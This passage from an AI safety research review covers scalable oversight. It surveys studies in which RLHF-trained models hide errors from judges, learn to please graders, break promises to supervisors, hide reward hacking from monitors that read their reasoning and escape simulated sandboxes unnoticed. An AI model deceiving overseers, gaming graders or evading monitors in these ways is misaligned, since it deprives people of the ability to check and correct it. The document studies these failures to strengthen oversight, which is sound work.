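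Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 (because it is harder to repair), and skipping the installation 0. If the person thinks that one in five silent logs hides a failure, they value a silent log at −1.2 on average. Hiding an error then raises the rating by 3.8 and makes the true outcome worse by 1. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discards errors, so always discarding them doesn't lower the rating of a success. Hiding a failure lowers the rating only if the person thinks that more than five in six silent logs hide one.

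Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. J is a generator's average true value, and J_obs is the average value the judge estimates. The difference J_obs − J equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. RLHF would ideally produce the generator that maximises J_obs, while the truly best generator maximises J. If neither generator maximises both, the RLHF generator has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation than the truly best generator, less underestimation, or both.

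They call the first of these deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. The second, overjustification, is also a problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the person takes silence as a sign of laziness, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read.

The proof assumes nothing about the generator's size. It covers a generator that has been fully optimised against the judge's estimates, so the relevant kind of scaling is optimisation pressure. Capability matters indirectly, because people give more capable agents longer jobs and then see a smaller share of the work. A judge who knew exactly how the generator behaves and reasoned perfectly would not overrate it on average. But reviewers base their suspicions on experience with earlier models, and each round of training can make those suspicions out of date.

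One remedy is to account for the judge's beliefs during training. In four toy tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while this version found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This method requires knowing what the judge believes about everything they cannot see, and even perfect knowledge of those beliefs sometimes leaves the judge's true preferences undetermined. Another option is to fully inspect some of the work. The theory assumes an idealised judge, but Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to real people, are consistent with it.

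### Learning what the grader wants

A generator can exploit a judge without a concept of a judge, just as an agent can learn to stop on a ramp without a concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether reinforcement learning also teaches models to work out what the grader rewards and then do it, which they call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model do the same thing.

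The method changes what a model believes about the grader by training two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code. If each copy uses the quotation marks its grader prefers, the model is following the grader rather than the leadership. The documents include an opposing preference from the leadership because a model trained only on the grader's preference may reasonably assume that users share it.

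They applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had received no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or EU law, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Its tendencies changed little in conflicts between two of the other authorities, so it was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

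A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of promises broken | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before it read any documents. The change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This good behaviour is awkward for an overseer because it depends on what the model thinks the overseer is checking. A test in which the agent could falsify a regulatory report showed the same pattern.

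Here, optimisation pressure increases while the model's size stays the same. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained until they cheated on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

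But the main result comes from a single training run and may not generalize. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. That could mean that Olmo's training does not produce reward-seeking, or that the documents failed to change what the model believed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, so they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

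More capable models might also become reward-seekers more easily with the same amount of training. A model has to know that graders exist before it can aim to please them, and OpenAI observes in a 2026 post on its alignment blog that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. Nobody has yet tested this by varying capacity alone.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, addresses why a trait such as reward-seeking would spread during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers verified the framework on several models and training set-ups.

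*Physics of RL*, a forum post that reasons with a toy model, hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a trick for one test suite earns an extra point, but only in one environment out of a hundred. It then averages 0.01 points per attempt. Asking what the grader probably checks might earn only 0.1 points, but it does so in every environment, so training reinforces it ten times as strongly. If the model trained only in the environment where the trick works, training would favor the trick. In the post's toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Training on more kinds of task is the usual remedy for a narrow exploit, but on this account it could encourage the model to study its grader instead.

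## Whether better generators make errors that are harder to catch

A generator can become harder to oversee even if it never learns about its grader. As it improves, it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain may be those a reviewer is least likely to notice. How much this matters depends on whether we care about the share of errors the judge misses or the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a generator is right 70% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 12.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the generator's accuracy rises to 95%, and the judge still accepts 90% of right answers but now accepts 60% of wrong ones, only 3.4% of the accepted answers are wrong.

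The earlier formula for the accepted-error rate is simpler in odds. With e again as the share of wrong outputs, m as the miss rate and a as the share of right outputs that the judge accepts,

odds that an accepted answer is wrong = e/(1 − e) × m/a

Accepted answers get worse only if m/a rises by a larger factor than e/(1 − e) falls. In the example, the generator's odds of error fall by a factor of eight while m/a only doubles. The damage a failing judge can do is also limited, because the miss rate can't exceed 100%. If the generator's error rate drops from 30% to below about 11%, accepted answers are less likely to be wrong even if the judge accepts every wrong answer.

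The judge contributes less in the second case, though. Reviewing cuts the error rate from 30% to 12.5% in the first case, but only from 5% to 3.4% in the second. If m equals a, reviewing doesn't change the error rate.

A low accepted-error rate can also be misleading, because it weights all errors equally. In the example, the rate falls by a factor of 3.7, but if the errors that get through are now more than 3.7 times as harmful on average, each accepted answer does more expected harm than before. That could easily happen if people give a better generator more important work. Deliberate deception is a harder case, because a deceptive generator can choose where to fail. It could plant flaws only where the reviewer can't find them, and if it did so in one answer in 10,000, the accepted-error rate would barely change.

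### Stronger generators and the same verifier

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured the miss rate by having each of 15 language models check answers from all 15. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and one was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics. The verifier read a problem and a worked solution, reasoned about them, and judged the solution correct or incorrect without seeing the reference answer. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues calculated miss rates only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

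When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it missed 32% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those made by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers missed a larger share of errors from stronger generators, in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. They also accepted right answers from stronger generators slightly more often.

The likely reason is that weaker models make more obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves halfway through. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for such errors, and it found fewer as generators became more capable. A strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, leaving no contradiction for the verifier to find. Mistakes shared by the two models may also contribute, since Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer.

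Harder problems do not seem to be the explanation, because the miss rate had no clear relationship with difficulty. Verifiers did reject more right answers on harder problems, apparently because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier had made a mistake in its own solution. These extra rejections lower a in the formula, which also raises the accepted-error rate.

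Answers that a verifier accepts can still be more accurate when they come from a stronger generator. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points because GPT-4o could detect more of the smaller model's mistakes.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verifier accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy here is the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results only slightly more than using Qwen2.5-7B did.

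This is the most direct evidence that better generators make errors that are harder to catch. It concerns general ability rather than capacity, because the models also differed in family and training. The models are also well behind the best of late 2026, so the results can't show how far the trend continues. The true miss rates may be higher than those reported. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies score only the verdict, so a judge gets credit for rejecting a wrong solution even if it objected to a correct step.

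### Resampling until the tests pass

An earlier study, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), appears to have found the opposite. It reported that weaker models produce more "false positives", meaning faulty programs that pass the verifier. The study used the tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier, and much larger test suites to check which passing programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers.

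But their false positive rate is the accepted-error rate, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the miss rate. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and the tests miss 10% of its errors, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests miss 30%. If the tests never reject a correct program, 13% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Both papers' findings hold in this example. The *SpecBench* results for coding agents fit the same pattern.

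Stroebl and colleagues mainly studied the effect of using more computation per answer. A developer hoping to match an expensive model can have a cheap one keep writing programs until one passes. If each program is correct with probability p, and wrong but passes with probability f, the one that finally passes is correct with probability p/(p + f), so allowing more attempts can't raise accuracy above this limit. For some of the weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

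Extra attempts can even make the accepted programs worse. Imagine that half the tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Hard task | 1% | 4% | 95% |

With one attempt per task, nearly all the programs that pass the tests are for easy tasks, and 5% of the passing programs are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every task ends up with a passing program, and 41% of these are wrong. The model and the tests are the same in both cases, but the extra attempts go to tasks the model can't do.

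Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in real models, though it was much steeper in some than in others. When they assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if computation was free. This problem only requires a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong programs. Unlike overoptimisation, it doesn't depend on training or on picking the highest score.

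### People misled by training

The clearest evidence about human judges comes from an experiment that changed the generator's training but not its size. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers that two 7-billion-parameter models gave before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other did programming tasks.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
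|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | A reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | A reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so no accuracy gain offset the higher miss rates. The result is therefore more worrying than that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that generators with subtler errors also made fewer errors.

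After the model was trained, judges spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds rather than 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase in mistakes didn't come from reduced effort. Between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes, depending on the set-up, which also rules out a few gullible people as the cause. The programming result is less certain because only ten people took part. Judges who checked answers against a passage of about 5,000 tokens had three minutes, which is far too little to read it properly.

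Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it argued more consistently, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so judges had to rely more on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test that a judge wrote. The trained model's program passed 27% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the judges tried.

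When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The main cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment concerns optimisation pressure, so it doesn't show whether a 70-billion-parameter model with the same training would mislead people more.

### When the model is usually right

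A reviewer who knows how often a model is right has more reason to trust it as it improves. Suppose the reviewer finds a source that is four times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. If the model is right 75% of the time, the odds that this answer is right fall from 3:1 to 3:4, and the reviewer should reject it. If the model is right 95% of the time, the odds fall from 19:1 to 19:4, and the reviewer should accept it. A rational reviewer will therefore miss a larger share of errors as the model improves, unless the evidence also gets stronger.

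This affects how we should read some encouraging early results. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, people who could question a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simple explanation, which is that people answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. If a person knows the answers to a share h of the questions, and the model is right on a share k of those, this strategy beats the model alone by

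h × (1 − k)

With h at 20%, the gain is 6 percentage points when k is 70%, but only 1 point when k is 95%. The person accepts every error on questions they don't know, whatever the value of k. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), concludes that this strategy stops providing meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 versus 5.6). A second dataset showed a larger difference. But people may also send more messages about harder questions, and the pattern did not appear in reading comprehension.

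Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language) that few participants would know the answers to. In both experiments, the model was right on 75% of the questions and participants knew that it was usually right. In the first, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, and their final answers were 71% accurate, which was worse than if they had accepted all the model's answers. Some caught errors, often by getting the model to contradict itself. Since stronger generators contradict themselves less, that method will probably become less useful.

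In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. On average, the research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant might confirm one true claim in a wrong answer and then trust the whole answer more. A later group earned $15 for each correct answer, and they also became more confident in wrong answers on average.

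The information was often available. Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two of them scored higher than all 106 of the freelancers who had seen the model's answers, though two others did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer helps. The experiments also didn't compare weaker and stronger generators, so they show how deference can make a reviewer fail but not how quickly deference grows as generators improve. Recchia and colleagues note that one can conclude little about scalable oversight in general from the failure of these simple methods.

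### Help that reviewers rely on too much

A second AI model can help only if people use it where they need it. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

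They then showed raters different parts of the checker's work. Raters who saw its verdict and reasoning did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. This is over-reliance. Showing only the search results and quotations worked better:

| Accuracy on the low-confidence sentences | Unaided raters | Raters shown only evidence |
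|---|---|---|
| Checker's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Checker's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The small gain in the bottom row could be chance, but the evidence did not lower accuracy there. When people with this help judged the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, overall accuracy reached 90.3% with practised raters working unaided. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the checker's full output made them less accurate than they were on their own.

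A broader test found much less benefit. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with GPT-5-mini's on questions that ranged from science to spotting deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time and the model alone 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have added that many points to the model's score. The actual rule used confidence, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

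Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly from questions the model already got right. These tasks were so different from Jain and colleagues' that the smaller benefit can't be attributed to a stronger model.

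### Reviewing a long series of actions

An agent that edits files, runs commands and searches the web may ask for approval many times in a single job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people can't review this much material properly, because they have to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has done and judge each new action while doing their own work. After enough harmless requests, people stop reading closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Some experienced developers treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes the tests.

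Longer jobs can also undo the reassuring arithmetic for single answers. If each action is wrong with probability e, the reviewer misses a share m of the errors and a job has N actions, the chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − (1 − e·m)^N

This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them later.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 1% | 0.2% |
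| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |
| Actions per job | 100 | 1,000 |
| Jobs with an uncaught error | 26% | 70% |

Each of the newer agent's actions is safer, but its jobs are much more likely to contain an uncaught error. In this example, that is mainly because the jobs are longer. If they had 100 actions, only 11% would contain an uncaught error. Whether the longer job is worse overall depends on how much useful work it does and whether a single bad action can ruin it.

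Mitchell and colleagues also argue that reviewing agents' work makes people worse at reviewing it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that operators lose the skills they need to take over when an automated system fails. Someone who only approves code gets less practice at writing it, and may eventually struggle to recognise a bad design. If developers then train agents on these approvals, the training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

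This position paper supports its argument with research on other kinds of automation, early studies of AI use and developers' own accounts. It doesn't measure how miss rates change as agents improve. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters seem to be a counterexample, since their average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool gained practice. But they were researching claims themselves in short sessions. Skill loss is more likely when a reviewer mostly clicks "approve" and rarely has to work anything out.

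Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers fewer, more important decisions, grouping related actions together, and having people regularly do the task without AI. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. Recchia and colleagues' participants did this and still moved towards wrong answers, although most had little idea of the answer to begin with. Writing down a view first may work better for experts, whose initial views are better founded.

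Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. This directly estimates the miss rate and could show when a reviewer needs a break. But the planted errors would have to resemble the agent's own. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the errors that ordinary RLHF produced. Human reviewers might likewise catch most planted bugs and still miss the agent's own.

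## Whether a model's written reasoning stays informative as models grow

A reviewer who can't find the flaw in an answer may still find it in the reasoning behind the answer. Most leading models now write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. In a two-party loop, this text is the overseer's main evidence of how the model works, because nobody can read the model's billions of weights directly and a finished answer often reveals little. If an agent writes "the tests only try a file in /etc, so startswith() will pass" and then submits the function, the overseer sees a reason for using startswith() that the code doesn't show.

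There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative, because a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces. A calculation that needs more than that has to continue through the text, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. But a model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easier task, and it may not write down everything that affected its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the opportunity to monitor this reasoning as new and fragile. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes to them the view that we have this opportunity by luck and that it was not inevitable.

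Reasoning can also read well without reflecting what drove the answer. Suppose a prompt includes a colleague's remark that startswith() is fine. The model follows the remark but writes a tidy argument for startswith() that doesn't mention the colleague. This misleads the overseer about why the model chose it. A messy chain of thought containing "colleague wants startswith, go with that" would be more useful. Training a model to write solutions that are easier to follow doesn't by itself fix this.

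### How researchers measure it

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Researchers need a narrower definition for experiments. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses one from Guan and colleagues, which is how accurately a monitor can predict some specified property of what an agent does. The monitor is usually another language model rather than a person.

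Any such measurement depends on whether the monitor sees only the agent's actions, only the chain of thought, or everything. It also depends on what the monitor has to predict, which in some tests is process, such as whether the model used a particular theorem, and in others is influence, meaning why the model gave the answer it did.

Influence is the hardest to score because nobody has a record of the true reason for a model's choice. Researchers instead change the prompt and compare the results. Suppose the model uses startswith() in 30 of 100 runs without the colleague's remark and in 70 of 100 runs with it. The remark has an effect, but if it never makes the model avoid startswith(), about 30 of those 70 runs would have used it anyway, and no one can tell which ones. The label therefore describes many runs together, even though the monitor reads only one. If the rates were 50% and 53%,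 the difference might be chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases a filter that makes these estimates more robust when noise dominates.

The same release includes code for a score called g-mean². In statistics, the g-mean is the geometric mean of two rates: the share of bad cases that the monitor catches and the share of good cases that it clears. Squaring it gives their product. With m as the miss rate and a as the share of good cases accepted,

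g-mean² = (1 − m) × a

A drop in the monitorability score doesn't always mean that the monitor misses more bad runs. A monitor that catches 80% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. If the first monitor's score drops to 0.54, its miss rate may have doubled from 20% to 40%, or it may still catch 80% of bad runs but clear only 67.5% of good ones.

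We also can't tell from a low score whether the problem is in the reasoning or in the monitor reading it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail because the monitor is weak, even if the reasoning reveals plenty. When several indicators show a problem, the paper advises looking at the earliest condition in the chain that failed.

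### Control over what the reasoning contains

Much of the evidence on scaling comes from a proxy called controllability, which is how well a model can keep its reasoning within set limits. A model that can leave out a topic when asked might also be able to leave it out for its own purposes. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a LessWrong post about research done with OpenAI, describes tests in which a model must solve a problem under a constraint, such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed such constraints in its reasoning 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% in its final answers.

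OpenAI reports that in two families of open models, the larger ones controlled their written reasoning somewhat better, although the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Control fell when models thought for longer, when the problems were harder, and when the models had more reinforcement learning. On this evidence, greater model size makes concealment slightly easier, while longer thinking and more reinforcement learning make it harder.

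The finding about reinforcement learning has not held up in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over reasoning. The two results don't have to conflict, because "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training, and its effect on the reasoning probably depends on which parts of the output the reward is based on.

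An experiment at Google DeepMind supports this, showing that a model's reasoning can become less informative without the model getting bigger. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the Gemini 4 Argon safety card on a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

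Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough to keep it informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that a badly specified reward can also reduce monitorability. It lists several other suspected causes, including accidentally showing graders the reasoning and using one network to write both the reasoning and the answer. But according to the subtitle of *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards "spontaneously aligns reasoning". It would be a mistake to say that this kind of scaling always improves or always reduces monitorability.

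### Solving problems without writing anything down

Wang and colleagues' other proxy is how well a model does when it has to answer without a chain of thought. This bears more directly on capacity. They found that such ability improves as the perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining but before later training) goes down. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p is the probability it gave to each word or piece of a word that came next,

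perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Developers lower perplexity with larger models and more training text, but also with better text and better designs, so it doesn't measure size alone. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them.

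draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. That would help, because a correlation across models that differ in size, data and design can't say how much of the effect belongs to each.

AISI, which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

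AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working, and estimated how long each problem would take a strong competition student. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a broadly similar result in a separate estimate, using a different and more varied set of tasks. It found that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The model did so well that the tasks could barely measure this length. A forecast based on earlier models, with data up to April 2026, had suggested that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about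 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Size alone is unlikely to explain a jump that far ahead of the trend. As draganover notes, The Information has reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes the text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. This allows more unwritten computation without adding parameters. If the report is right, Astra is better evidence about the effects of architecture than about those of capacity.

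### What the Institute's other tests measure

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The study gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being asked.

AISI told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT.

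The monitor in this test saw only actions, so the result isn't evidence about written reasoning. The 45% figure is the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unnoticed, not the monitor's miss rate, so it would rise if models got better at escaping while the monitor stayed just as good. It also excludes refusals, which made up 64% of this model's runs, so unnoticed escapes were about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

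A more basic difficulty with all of these tests is that models now often notice them. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Measurements may therefore differ depending on whether the agent knows about them, and it isn't obvious which kind is the better guide to normal use.

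Direct tests show a decline, at least between particular models. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind has said much the same about Gemini 4 Argon. These are again comparisons of finished products, so they can't isolate the effect of capacity.

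### Does capacity reduce transparency?

It is tempting to go from these trends to a rule that larger models are less transparent. A simple model of the problem shows why that needs care. Suppose a task takes a skilled person h minutes, and the generator can do k minutes' worth of it without writing. If it writes down only what it must, the share of the work that appears in its reasoning is

1 − k/h

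or zero if k is larger than h. Taking k from AISI's results gives:

| Work the task needs | Earlier model (k = 6) | GPT-6 Astra (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 85% | 0% |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 33% |
| 400 minutes | 98.5% | 90% |

The newer model needs to write out less of its reasoning on any given task. But if users move from 40-minute tasks with the old model to 400-minute tasks with the new one, the share that must be written out rises from 85% to 90%. Someone comparing the models in ordinary use would therefore see the reasoning become longer and perhaps more revealing, even though a fixed test would show the opposite.

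The formula is optimistic about oversight, however, because it assumes the model can use k only once. A model might be able to do another 40 minutes' worth of unwritten work after each line it writes, so a 400-minute task might need only about ten lines.

The misbehaviour an overseer wants to catch may also be a small part of the task. A job may take 400 minutes, but deciding to ignore an instruction takes much less. An agent could write pages of honest reasoning about the code and nothing about that decision. This is one way monitoring can fail even when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* replaces the usual yes-or-no question of whether that writing is necessary with several levels of necessity. The relevant h is the difficulty of the misbehaviour, which doesn't automatically grow when people hand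 over longer jobs.

The most important comparisons hold the task fixed. The genetics-style tests do this by giving small and large models the same constraints, and they find a modest effect of size. But the same problem is easier for a large model than for a small one, and control falls as problems get harder, so some of the apparent effect of size may be an effect of relative difficulty. Testing the models on problems that each solves at the same rate would help separate the two. AISI's mathematics test also fixes difficulty, but it compares whole models, and it measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, rather than what it omits when it does write.

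*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It tested two open looped models, called Ouro, on the same eight tasks while varying how many times each model ran its layers. The number of parameters stayed the same, so only the amount of unwritten computation changed. The monitorability scores changed with depth. The paper checked whether changes in task performance or output length explained this, and neither did. Between four loops and eight, the correlation between changes in length and changes in monitorability was 0.248 across 32 comparisons, which is not statistically significant. That is too few comparisons to rule out a moderate effect of length, but the result suggests that counting words is a poor way to judge how informative written reasoning is.

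Some models don't fit a rule about capability. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that even the weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's. Something in how Google trains its models probably matters more here than their size or recency.

Training can also make reasoning more monitorable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a training stage that rewards mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable for different reasons, including earlier training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The added stage also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning in models whose monitorability had not been degraded.

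This is a direct counterexample to the idea that a single model's transparency can only go down. But the training raises I(C;Y), the mutual information between the chain of thought C and the output Y, whereas transparency in the earlier argument was about the mechanism M. If a model picks answer B first and then makes up a case for it, its reasoning predicts its output perfectly without showing how it chose B. Bakker and Anwar find that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is some evidence against this kind of rationalization. Predicting Y may be enough for an overseer who only wants warning of a harmful output.

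I read the evidence as showing only that better pretraining gives models the capacity to do more without writing out their reasoning, and that what they then write depends heavily on the rest of their training.

### Whether other tools can make up for it

One reply is that written reasoning was always a stopgap. Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal activity directly, and that activity includes any reasoning the model leaves out of its text. If interpretability tools worked well enough, an overseer could lose the chain of thought and still know more about the model's reasoning than before.

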